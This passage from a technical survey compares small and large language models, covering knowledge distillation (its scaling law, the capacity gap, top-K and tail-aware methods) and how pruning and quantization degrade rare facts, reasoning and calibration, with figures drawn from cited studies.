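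Training explains only part of the disagreement. Even the two reasoning models disagreed most at the start of each sentence, after which disagreement fell quickly. Common mismatches between the large model and the instruction-following one included "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which can change the direction of an argument. Fu's router also used the large model most at the beginning and end of each line of thought. These decision points recur throughout an answer, so the strong concentration of disagreement near the start in Shen's results may be specific to base models, which have not learned to begin with a long deliberation.

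*LightReasoner* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how KL divergence was distributed across tokens in solutions to school mathematics problems. The paper compares specialist mathematics models of 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters with a general model of 0.5 billion. The divergence was below 0.1 nats on 60% of tokens and above 0.4 on 20%. It averaged 1.99 nats where the models' top choices differed and 0.166 where they matched, though a tenth of the tokens with matching top choices still had a divergence above 0.4.

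These figures allow a rough estimate of how concentrated the gap is. If nearly all of the mismatched tokens have a divergence above 0.4, about 11% of tokens are mismatched, because 11% plus a tenth of the other 89% makes 20%. The average divergence is then 0.11 × 1.99 + 0.89 × 0.166, or 0.37 nats, and the mismatched tokens supply about 60% of it. The gap is therefore heavily concentrated, but about 40% of it still lies on tokens where the two models would write the same word.

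Differences in training confound the comparison here too. On the same kind of problem, the mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 38 points higher than the general model with 0.5 billion, but it also scored 35 points higher than a general model of its own size.

### Whether these are rare cases

A small model and a large one disagree strongly at only a few positions in any one text, but nearly every long text contains some. At a rate of 2.8% of tokens, a mathematical solution of 1,000 tokens contains about 28 meaningful divergences. Poor decisions by the small model therefore put nearly every long problem at risk. Missing facts cause failures only on the particular questions that need them, and someone could use the model for months without needing the birthplace of an obscure chemist.

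The two kinds of rarity overlap to some extent. Fu's team found that less common tokens were more likely to be divergent, and that the divergence rate was highest in question answering, where one would expect facts to matter most. But these questions also allow more ways to phrase and organize an answer, and the team did not check which divergent tokens stated a fact. Words like "wait" and "suppose" appear often in a small model's training data, but the model still can't reliably predict when to use them.

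That kind of gap is easier to narrow than a gap in factual knowledge. Reasoning training raised the small Qwen3 model's score by 30 points without adding parameters. A "wait" at the right point gives a model another chance to reason, but it does not supply a fact the model never stored, such as a person's birthplace.

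## What a small model learns when trained on a large model's outputs

Distillation is the most direct way to make a small model (the student) resemble a large one (the teacher), because it trains the student to match the teacher's predictions. It lets the student learn from less text but does not raise the limit that the student's size sets on how well it can predict. Even well-trained students often disagree with their teachers. What the student learns about the less likely words in each prediction depends on how the developer sets up the training.

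### The probabilities of wrong answers

Training a small model on a large model's outputs is an older idea than today's language models. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted to use the predictions of large ensembles, which combine the outputs of many models, on devices with little memory or computing power, such as hearing aids. They ran unlabelled data through an ensemble, recorded its scores and trained a small neural network to reproduce them. The small networks had about a thousandth as many parameters but were often just as accurate. An ensemble is unusually easy to shrink, though, because its members all learned the same task and store much of the same information.

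Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the method distillation and explained why it works. A classifier given a picture of a BMW assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The training label is just "BMW", but the teacher's full list of probabilities, called soft targets, also shows which wrong answers are closer to the right one. A student can learn from this how the teacher generalizes.

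These probabilities may be too small to affect training, so the team softened them with a temperature T. A network first calculates a raw score z for each answer, then converts the scores to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the teacher is given a handwritten 2 and assigns a probability of one in a million to "3" and one in a billion to "7". If we ignore the other digits, a temperature of 5 raises these to 5.8% and 1.5%. The student can now learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

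In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A network about half its size made 146 errors with ordinary training but only 74 when it also learned from the large network's soft targets. Distillation therefore captured 91% of the large network's advantage. (The large network had also benefited from techniques against overfitting that the small one lacked, so the difference was not all due to size.)

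The team then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After a single adjustment to how readily the student answered "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned from the teacher's probabilities which images of other digits resembled a 3. This worked because "3" was a possible answer for every image. But a teacher's probabilities after "The capital of Australia is" contain little or no information about where an obscure chemist was born, so a student is unlikely to learn that fact unless its training text covers the subject.

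Speech recognition gave a similar result. An ensemble of ten models classified 61.1% of short stretches of sound correctly, compared with 58.9% for one model trained normally. A single model distilled from the ensemble scored 60.8%, which is 86% of the ensemble's gain. Hinton and colleagues mention related work in which the teacher was one larger speech model rather than an ensemble, and the best student closed only 28% of the gap with its teacher.

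### The distillation scaling law

Soft targets suit language because text shows only one continuation at each position. Ordinary training on "She ordered a cup of tea" makes "tea" more likely, but the model needs many similar sentences to learn how often the word is "coffee". A teacher's probabilities give the likelihood of both words in one example.

To measure how much this helps, Busbridge and colleagues trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from their teachers' probabilities, on text that the teachers had not trained on. The researchers left the temperature at 1 because higher values made the students worse. Several next words are often reasonable in language, so the original probabilities are already informative.

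They fitted this formula to 697 distillation runs:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_S is the student's loss on real text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it was trained on.

- L_T is the teacher's loss. Everything after it is the extra loss that comes from copying the teacher imperfectly.
- L_T^(−c₀) grows as the teacher improves, since a better teacher is harder to copy. With the fitted c₀ of 2.549, improving the teacher's loss from 2.5 to 2.0 nats multiplies this factor by 1.77.
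- The factor in square brackets compares the teacher with L₀, the loss that the student would reach through ordinary training on the same amount of text. It is close to 1 if the teacher is much better than that, but only 0.11 if the two losses are equal. A student can therefore copy a weak teacher almost perfectly.
- The last factor covers the student's own limits. It has nearly the same form as the size and data terms in Hoffmann's formula.

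In the formula, the teacher's size and training data matter only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained on a lot of text therefore produces a student with the same loss as a larger teacher trained on less would, if the two teachers have equal losses. The formula predicts students' losses to within about 1%, but it can't describe the cases in which a student larger than its teacher reached a lower loss than the teacher's. This happened only with limited training, and with more text the student's loss rose back towards the teacher's.

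### One billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter teacher

By the team's curve for ordinary training, a teacher with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens would have a loss of 2.02 nats, and a student with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens would have a loss of 2.37. If the student is distilled from that teacher instead, the three factors after L_T are 0.167, 0.692 and 2.257. Their product is 0.26, so the student's loss would be 2.02 + 0.26 = 2.28 nats.

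Distillation closes about 27% of the gap between the two models. Ordinary training would need about 56 billion tokens to reach the same loss, so the student needs only about a third as much text. The advantage shrinks as the amount of text grows:

| Student's training tokens | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.37 | 2.28 |
| 200 billion | 2.20 | 2.18 |
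| 2 trillion | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Unlimited | 2.08 | 2.10 |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and differences of 0.02 nats are within the formula's error, so the crossing point is uncertain. But the experiments support the trend, since distillation never produced a lower loss than ordinary training when given enough text or computation. The two methods find parameter values in different ways, but the student has the same number of parameters in both cases and can represent the same set of predictions. Distillation should therefore reach the same limit as ordinary training if the teacher is ideally chosen, and its loss ends slightly higher with any other teacher.

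If distillation can't lower the limit, then the shares estimated earlier from loss curves for models with unlimited training text also apply to distilled models. A student with 1 billion parameters can approach its limit sooner by learning from a teacher with 1 trillion parameters, but it can't get past that limit.

Distillation can save text without saving computation. In the example, the teacher also has to process all 20 billion tokens, which takes more than twice as much computation as training the student on them. Together, the two steps take slightly more computation than ordinary training on 56 billion tokens. Training the teacher would take about 49 times as much computation as training the student. When Busbridge's team included the teacher's training, ordinary training did at least as well as distillation at every compute budget. Distillation makes sense if the teacher already exists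 or has other uses, and a well-chosen teacher can then produce a better student on a modest compute budget.

### When a better teacher produces a worse student

A stronger teacher gives the student a target that is better but harder to copy. Beyond some point, the added difficulty outweighs the benefit of the better target, and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The formula shows it for a student with 198 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens, with each teacher trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

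| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 546 million | 2.51 | 2.54 | 0.03 |
| 2.7 billion | 2.18 | 2.45 | 0.28 |
| 7.75 billion | 2.00 | 2.47 | 0.46 |

Ordinary training would give this student a loss of 2.48. Training on the weakest teacher's outputs gives a higher loss, even though the student copies that teacher closely. The middle teacher helps most. The strongest teacher, 39 times the student's size, helps less, although its own loss is much lower. The harm is only about 0.015 nats, less than the formula's error, but students also got worse in this way in the actual experiments.

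A better teacher can make a student better at predicting text but worse at matching the teacher's predictions. The KL divergence between teacher and student rose with every improvement in the teacher, including improvements that lowered the student's loss.

Busbridge and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple mathematical model that limits the total strength of what a model learns. Suppose the truth consists of four patterns, each with a strength of 1, and the squares of a teacher's strengths can add up to at most 2.25. A teacher that can represent only two patterns learns both at full strength. A teacher that can represent all four has to spread its strength and learns each at 0.75. The second teacher is much better overall, with a squared error of 0.25 instead of 2. But a student that can represent only two patterns does worse with the second teacher, because it learns them at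 0.75 instead of 1 and can't learn the other two. Its squared error rises from 2 to 2.125.

Real language models don't have such a simple limit, so this shows only how a capacity gap could arise. The same effect appeared in small neural networks trained on an artificial task, as long as the task mixed easy and hard cases. Giving the teacher more training data could harm the student as much as making the teacher larger, which again suggests that the effect depends on how good the teacher is.

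The team also examined where the 198-million-parameter students fell short. When a student was confident about the next token, its teacher was usually about as confident. They differed mainly where the teacher was very confident and the student was not, and this mismatch grew with the size of the teacher. The pattern would appear if the student had not learned particular items that the teacher had, such as a name. However, the team did not check which tokens were involved, and some of the mismatch is a statistical effect, because any imperfect copy of a model will tend to be less confident than the model in the places where the model is most confident.

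### Students that could match their teachers but don't

A much smaller student can't match its teacher exactly, and even a student of the same size often doesn't. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* tested this mostly with image classifiers. The researchers distilled a network into another with the same architecture, using pictures from 100 classes. Even with the largest training set they tried, the student chose the same class as its teacher on fewer than 80% of the test images. With less training data, the student agreed with the teacher even less often but was more accurate than the teacher, which is possible only if it didn't copy some of the teacher's mistakes.

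The researchers also used an ensemble of five networks as the teacher. The best student agreed with it on 86% of the test images. But students of a completely different teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as often, so most of this agreement came from both models being right. (Two models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if neither learned from the other.)

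Larger students, other network designs and more varied training data hardly helped. The students did not fully match their teachers even on the images they had trained on. In one experiment with a smaller network, agreement on the training images was 79% after the usual amount of training and 83% after about seventeen times as much.

The student could have matched the teacher perfectly by having the same parameter values. To test whether training could find those values, the researchers started students from a mixture of random values and the teacher's final ones. Students reached almost perfect agreement with the teacher when its values made up at least 37.5% of the mixture, but settled on a worse solution at 25% or less. The students evidently had enough capacity, but the training method failed to find the right parameters.

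There is less evidence for language models, but it supports the same conclusion. Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*, distilled a 34-million-parameter model into students of the same size and design. A student trained on the teacher's full list of probabilities over about two billion tokens had a loss of 1.489 nats, compared with 1.442 for the teacher, so it was not a perfect copy.

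Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested agreement more directly. They distilled students with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters from larger Qwen and Llama models and compared them with students trained ordinarily on the same examples. In mathematics, distillation improved the smallest Qwen student by 10.4% and the largest by 0.2%. Students that agreed more often with their teachers' final answers were not significantly more accurate, and better teachers did not reliably produce better students. The teacher's own training on the task did matter, and without it distillation could lower a student's performance by up to 40%.

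Ramesh's team also found that accurate students often did not reproduce their teachers' reasoning. This evidence is weaker because the team measured how much the wording of the two models' explanations overlapped, so a student that took the same steps in different words would score low. The training also adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how closely the students could imitate their teachers.

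An improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a student has become more like its teacher. Closer imitation can still be useful. Among the students of the image ensembles, the one closest to its teacher was always the best calibrated, meaning its probabilities best matched how often it was right, though it was not always the most accurate.

### Sharper text, narrower coverage

A developer can also train the student on text the teacher generates. The result then depends on how the words are sampled. If the most likely words are picked more often than the teacher's probabilities imply, the text will leave out many of the less likely continuations, and the student won't be trained on them.

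In *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, Cha and Cho (2025) describe this as a trade-off between precision and coverage (which they call recall). Precision is the average log-probability of the student's output under the true distribution, so it is high when the output is realistic. Coverage is the average log-probability that the student gives to real data, which is the ordinary loss with the sign reversed, so a student with poor coverage has a high loss.

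They first studied points on a plane instead of words. The true distribution had eight separate clusters, but the student could represent only one. When it trained on real points, it spread its single cluster over the middle of the plane, where there were hardly any. The researchers then trained a teacher with four clusters, each covering about two of the real ones, and sharpened it so that nearly all its samples came from the cluster with the greatest weight. A student trained on those samples gave very different results:

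| Training of the student | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| On real points | −20.26 | −2.64 |
| On the sharpened teacher's samples | −0.70 | −42.45 |

Almost everything the distilled student produced was realistic, but it had learned only a small part of the real distribution, and its loss on real data was 42 nats instead of 2.6.

Cha and Cho then repeated the experiment with language models. A model with 1.7 billion parameters served as the true distribution. They trained a teacher with 360 million parameters on that model's text, then trained a student with 135 million parameters on the teacher's text. The more selective the teacher was, the more fluent but less varied the student's text became.

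This trade-off comes mainly from sharpening the teacher's probabilities toward its most likely words. A student trained on the unaltered probabilities also learns about the less likely words. Busbridge and colleagues found that students trained this way were well calibrated on real text. Students trained only on the teacher's single most likely token, the extreme case of sharpening, became overconfident, and more training made this worse. Sharpening is common when models generate text, so many students trained on such text probably lose some coverage. That loss may be acceptable in a chatbot, since users want one good answer, but it is a problem for a model that has to estimate how likely the less obvious answers are.

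### Learning only the teacher's top five tokens

Busbridge's team calculated that storing a teacher's full predictions over a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens takes 129 kilobytes per position, or about 260 petabytes for two trillion tokens. Developers can save space by keeping only the most likely tokens at each position and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. In the team's experiments, keeping the top 128 raised the student's loss by 0.11 nats. Adding the actual next token to the training target brought the loss back to within 0.01 nats of full distillation.

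Such a small cut does so much damage because the student learns to give the missing tokens almost no probability. Suppose a teacher gives its top five tokens a total probability of 0.80. Scaling them up to 1 multiplies each one by 1.25. If the next token is one of the five, a student that has learned the new probabilities has a loss 0.22 nats lower than the teacher's. If the token is one of the others, the student's loss is enormous. (Felicio, by contrast, found that grouping all tokens outside the top 64 hardly changed the KL divergence, but grouping them keeps their total probability.)

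Guo and colleagues measured both effects in students they trained on simple children's stories. The students differed only in how many of the teacher's top tokens they learned from. The median loss, which half the tokens exceed, describes a typical token. The 95th percentile is the loss that only the worst 5% of tokens exceed. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded 200 stories by each student from 1 to 5.

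| Model | Average loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

As K, the number of the teacher's most likely tokens kept for training, falls, the student gets better at predicting the typical token but much worse at predicting difficult ones. At the median, the top-5 student gives the correct token a probability of 0.59, compared with 0.53 for the student trained on all tokens. At the 95th percentile of difficulty, its probability is only 0.0004, about an eighth of the other student's. Removing the unlikely tokens from each of the teacher's predictions therefore makes the student fail badly at rare positions.

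The top-5 student has the worst average loss but the best grade. This makes sense for short stories, because a model that gives unlikely words little probability rarely writes a strange one. But the differences in grade are small, and all the grades are low. The grades cover qualities such as grammar and coherence, not recall of rare facts.

Median and average loss can also diverge without distillation. Guo's team taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters 120 invented facts and tested it with reworded questions. Between the fifth and twelfth passes through the training examples, the average loss rose by 60%, but the share of wrong answers rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. The median loss was already almost zero, and the average rose because the highest losses grew.

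Average loss still seems a sound measure for comparing ordinary models of different sizes. The team also trained models that differed only in size, learning rate and length of training, and average and median loss ranked 96% of pairs the same way, compared with only 51% in the distilled group. Median loss can miss what a small model lacks, because two models that differ on only 2% of tokens, as in one of the first section's examples, may have identical medians.

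### Giving the unlikely tokens more weight

Dasgupta, Cohn and Baldwin (2026), in *Don't Ignore the Tail*, did the opposite of cutting off the unlikely tokens. They start from the fact that the KL divergence between a teacher and a student splits exactly into two parts:

KL = KL for the top K, with the rest grouped as one entry + (teacher's total probability for the rest) × KL within the rest

In the earlier example, the teacher gives "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the student gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With K set to 1, the first part compares 0.90 and 0.10 with 0.60 and 0.40, which gives 0.2263 nats. The teacher splits its remaining probability 80 to 20 between "Sydney" and "Melbourne", and the student splits its remaining probability 75 to 25. The divergence between these splits is 0.007 nats, and multiplying it by the teacher's remaining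 probability of 0.10 gives 0.0007. Ordinary distillation therefore does very little to teach the student how the teacher ranks the two wrong cities.

The team's method, tail-aware distillation, multiplies the second part by a constant, usually 2, and divides it by the average probability of the rest across the passage. If that average were 0.10, the second part would count twenty times as much, contributing 0.014 nats. The student's target stays the same, because both parts are zero only when its probabilities equal the teacher's.

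The team trained each student on about two billion tokens, using one graphics processor for up to a week. The table shows the average score on eight tests, mostly of common sense and elementary science, and the calibration error (lower is better). K was 10.

| Teacher and student | Score, ordinary | Score, tail-aware | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, tail-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
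| Phi-2, 2.8 billion to 1.1 billion | 49.1 | 50.3 | 1.45 | 1.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion to 1.2 billion | 44.9 | 46.3 | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion to 2 billion | 45.8 | 47.0 | 1.27 | 1.17 |

The conference version of *Don't Ignore the Tail* also reports especially large gains in mathematics.

Tail-aware students also had a lower KL divergence from their teachers on new text than students trained with the ordinary KL divergence. If training worked perfectly, minimizing the KL divergence directly should give the lowest value that a student of that size can reach. Part of the shortfall in ordinary distillation therefore seems to come from the training method, as it did for the image classifiers. Both methods also trained the students to predict the real next token, so the gain may come partly from giving the teacher more influence. The students had only about two training tokens per parameter,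 and longer training might narrow the gap between the two methods.

Guo's team got better stories by training the student on only the teacher's top five tokens, while Dasgupta and colleagues got better test scores by emphasizing the unlikely tokens. These results are compatible because the two teams changed the training in different ways and judged the students by different standards. Using only the top five tokens changes the target, so a student that matched the target perfectly would still differ from its teacher. Tail-aware distillation keeps the teacher's distribution as the target and changes only how much each kind of error counts.

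The standards also measure different things. A story depends mostly on the words a model is likely to choose, so small errors in the probabilities of other words hardly matter. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities a model gives to set answers, which may all fall outside its five most likely continuations. KL divergence and calibration also depend on the whole distribution. Guo's results agree with Dasgupta's on this point, since the top-5 student had the worst average loss.

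Neither team tested the other's method by its own standard, so it is unknown whether tail-aware students write worse stories. Tail-aware training is more clearly the better choice for estimating a large model's probabilities. If the large model gives an outcome a probability of 2% and five others are more likely, a student that learns only from the top five will give that outcome a probability near zero.

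## What is lost first when a large model is pruned or quantized

A developer can shrink a large model after training by deleting some of its parameters (pruning) or storing each one with fewer bits (quantization). A model that was small from the start may never have learned a rare fact because it was still learning more common things, but a compressed model starts with everything the large model knew. Researchers can therefore reduce its storage step by step and see what is lost. Large models usually lose little at four bits per parameter, and many collapse at two. In between, the damage is uneven, but rare facts are not always lost first.

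### How the two methods work

Nearly all of a model's parameters are weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its internal signals. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, the most that four bits can distinguish. If a group of 128 weights runs from −0.15 to 0.15, the levels are 0.02 apart, and rounding moves a weight by at most 0.01. Two bits allow only four levels, 0.10 apart, so rounding can move a weight by up to 0.05.

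The simplest kind of pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Wanda chooses which weights to remove based on both their size and the strength of the signal they multiply, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones. Other methods remove whole layers. Most pruning and quantization methods need calibration data, a small sample of text that the developer runs through the model to see which weights affect its output most.

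### How far precision can fall

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, compressed three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters and measured their perplexity on about 8,000 tokens of Wikipedia. The table shows their results converted to the rise in loss, in nats. AWQ and AQLM are quantization methods, and AQLM is designed for very low precision.

| Compression | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
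|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, AWQ | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 bits, AWQ | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 2 bits, AWQ | 9.5 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| 2 bits, AQLM | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 30% of weights removed, Wanda | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 50% removed, Wanda | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 70% removed, Wanda | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

At four bits, the models still give the right token, in geometric mean, about 95% of the probability they gave it before quantization. At two bits, AWQ raises the Llama model's perplexity from 7 to 94,354. AQLM avoids this collapse, so whether a model collapses depends on the quantization method as well as the number of bits.

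Other studies also found the break at this point. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, quantized Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters with GPTQ, a common method. Accuracy was close to guessing at two bits, usable at three and nearly normal above that. Felicio found that simple rounding to two bits changed a model's top choice on 94–100% of tokens.

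Pruning saves less storage than quantization for the same increase in loss. If a developer removes half of the weights and keeps the rest at 16 bits, the model needs 9 bits per original weight, 8 for the values and 1 to record which weights remain. This pruning raises the loss by 0.29 to 0.58 nats, while quantization to four bits raises it by about 0.05 nats.

A model that has learned from more text may have less precision to spare. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that the extra loss from working in four bits grows with the amount of training data. (In those experiments the internal signals had four bits too, which is harsher than rounding only the weights.)

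### Equal storage: a rounded large model or an exact small one

A model with 8 billion parameters at four bits each takes up 4 gigabytes, the same as a model with 2 billion parameters at 16 bits each. To estimate which predicts better, we can compare how much rounding worsens prediction in Wu's results with how much having fewer parameters worsens it in the corrected Hoffmann formula, assuming unlimited training text.

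| Precision of the 8-billion model | Total storage (bits) | 16-bit model of equal storage | Loss added by rounding | Loss added by smaller size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 32 billion | 2 billion parameters | 0.04–0.05 | 0.11 |
| 3 bits | 24 billion | 1.5 billion parameters | 0.15–0.29 | 0.14 |
| 2 bits, AQLM | 16 billion | 1 billion parameters | 0.31–0.48 | 0.18 |

The large model predicts better than the small one at four bits and worse at two. At three bits they are probably about equal, because the formula seems to understate how much loss a smaller size adds. It predicts a gap of 0.18 nats between models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but Kim measured 0.23 between the OLMo-2 models of those sizes. The estimate is rough because the figures for loss from quantization and loss from smaller size come from different models and texts.

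Direct tests also favour a larger model at moderate precision over a smaller one at full precision when both use similar storage. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 68.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly at six bits per parameter, using about 10.2 billion bits. A model with 0.6 billion parameters uses 9.6 billion bits at its full 16-bit precision, but its score there was within noise of the 51.2% it scored at six bits. Four bits is not safe for every model, however, since the smaller model scored only 35.1% at that precision.

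*Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) compares reasoning models that use similar total memory, including the memory they need to generate text. A model with 4 billion parameters at four bits outperformed one with 1.7 billion at eight bits, even though the smaller model could write 18,000 tokens per answer and the larger one only 10,000.

The best precision is lower if the developer trains the model with the rounding in place, because the weights can adapt to it. *QuEST* (2025) reports that around four bits gives the best trade-off between size and quality, slightly ahead of three. For a budget of 8 gigabytes, the scaling law in *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) puts the best precision even lower, at two bits with evenly spaced levels, or one bit if a clustering method chooses the levels.

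These results show that a model can keep most of its performance with fewer than 16 bits per parameter, but not that a model with far fewer parameters can hold a large model's knowledge. A developer can quantize the small model too, and the large model keeps its advantage at equal precision.

### Steady accuracy, different answers

Research on what compression destroys predates today's language models. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and gradually removed weights during training. Removing half of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%. Removing 90% lowered it to 72.6%, but accuracy on 637 classes shifted significantly relative to the average. Some classes did better than the average and others worse, and the losses were larger than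 the gains. Rounding the weights to eight bits instead caused significant shifts in only 119 classes.

The team then looked for individual images that pruned and unpruned networks usually labeled differently. At 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of the test set. Even the unpruned networks classified only 40% of them correctly. People who examined a sample judged that 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of other images, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%. The fragile images were thus atypical and often ambiguous, but not necessarily rare.

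Language models show a similar pattern. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports that six ways of quantizing them changed accuracy on seven tests by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. The switches nearly cancel out, even though a changed wrong answer can become another wrong one, because wrong answers tend to have a smaller lead in probability over the next choice and so change more often. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the first choice of Llama 2 70B led the second by an average of 0.76 in probability when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

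Suppose that a model with those rates starts with 660 right answers out of 1,000. It loses 33 of them. It also changes 45 wrong answers, and if a third of those land on the right option, it gains 15. Accuracy falls by 1.8 points, although 48 answers have switched. (The real gain is usually somewhat larger, because the remaining options are not equally likely.)

Switches affected 2–4% of answers on TriviaQA, a set of fairly easy trivia questions, and 12–30% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This fits the earlier evidence that a few changed tokens can redirect a long chain of reasoning. Larger models switched less often, though Llama 2 70B still changed 3–8% of its answers when quantized to four bits.

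### Remembering a fact and reading it in the prompt

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), Jin, Clement and colleagues compared how pruning affects a model's recall of facts and its use of information in the prompt. They pruned four models of 13 billion to 33 billion parameters with SparseGPT, and measured what share of the weights they could remove before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value. They could remove 30% when the models had to answer TriviaQA questions from memory, but 50% when the prompt included a passage with the answer. When the passage gave an invented answer that contradicted the real one, so that memory was no help, the limit was 70%. The models could also lose 60% of their weights and still learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt.

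Separately trained models of different sizes showed the same order. A pruned model resembles a small one in at least this respect, and either can make up for some missing facts if the user supplies a document that contains them.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that knowledge survives compression best. After Wanda removed half of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. However, their knowledge tests are multiple choice, and guessing alone earns 25% on MMLU. The model's MMLU score fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, which is 66% of the original score but only 43% of the original advantage over guessing. Its GSM8K score, where guessing is of little use, fell from 76.8% to 19.5%, a quarter of the original. Reasoning still suffered more, but knowledge held up much less well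 than the headline figure suggests.

Multiple choice also helps a model by showing it the answer. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 8B the same questions with and without answer choices, before and after removing half of its weights with the pruning method Wanda. Among the questions that the original model got right in both formats, the pruned model could still pick the right answer but no longer write it for 12% of those in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

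In these cases the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth in the pruned model's predictions, so pruning had lowered the answer's rank without erasing it. Across a sample of questions, pruning reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model wrote its most likely answer. But the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in ten random attempts barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Showing the model one worked example reduced the gap between the original and pruned models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. Smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognize the answer as well.

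When compression demotes the right answer, a user may still get it by asking several times or rephrasing the question, but its lower probability is a loss for anyone who needs the large model's probabilities.

Some failures do not involve knowledge. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) found that when they removed whole structures from a model, its ability to follow instructions collapsed first. Much of the apparent loss of subject knowledge was probably a failure to respond coherently to the prompt. But instruction following does not always fail first. When von Rad tested Wanda, which deletes individual weights, on Llama, instruction following kept 73% of its score, a much larger share than reasoning kept.

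### Rare words, obscure facts and other languages

The clearest evidence that rare knowledge is lost first comes from small models at very low precision. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 models of 0.35 billion to 14 billion parameters on the definitions of 429 rare English words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20–67% of the definitions they had previously given correctly. In all eight of these models, the loss was greater for rare words than for a set of 100 common ones, significantly so in six. One model that had correctly defined "dirge" no longer identified it as a word, but still wrote sentences about taking "a dirge through Europe".

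Most models above about 3 billion parameters kept nearly all their definitions. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 67% of them, while the 7-billion-parameter model lost 4%. The most common four-bit format caused no clear damage to any model with at least 1 billion parameters.

Average loss predicted this damage poorly. Compression raised two models' loss on Wikipedia text by almost the same amount, 0.37 and 0.39 nats, but the first model lost 3.6% of its definitions and the second lost 43.6%.

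Wu's team found a different pattern for facts. They sorted about 14,000 questions from PopQA into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Compressed models still did best on popular subjects, but in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression, they kept a larger proportion of the original model's accuracy on the most obscure third than on the most popular third. The same was true in 82 of 105 combinations on a second dataset, Head-to-Tail.

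This result counts against the idea that compression simply deletes facts from the rarest upward. But it does not show that rare facts are safer, because models can guess some answers. A person's name, for instance, may suggest a country. Suppose a model answers 45% of popular questions and 15% of obscure ones, and in each group 10 points come from guesses that survive compression. If pruning erases half of the facts the model really knew, accuracy falls to 27.5% on popular questions and 12.5% on obscure ones. The model then keeps 61% of its accuracy on the first group and 83% on the second, although it has forgotten the same proportion of real facts in both. Even if it forgot every obscure fact, it would keep 67% of its accuracy on that group. (These numbers are invented, and how much of the real pattern comes from guessing is unknown.)

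Wu and colleagues also show that average scores can hide many new errors. Under mild compression, such as quantization to four bits or the removal of 30% of the weights, 22–35% of the PopQA answers that had been right became wrong. The models typically gave these new wrong answers a confidence of 0.4 to 0.6, so a user would get little warning.

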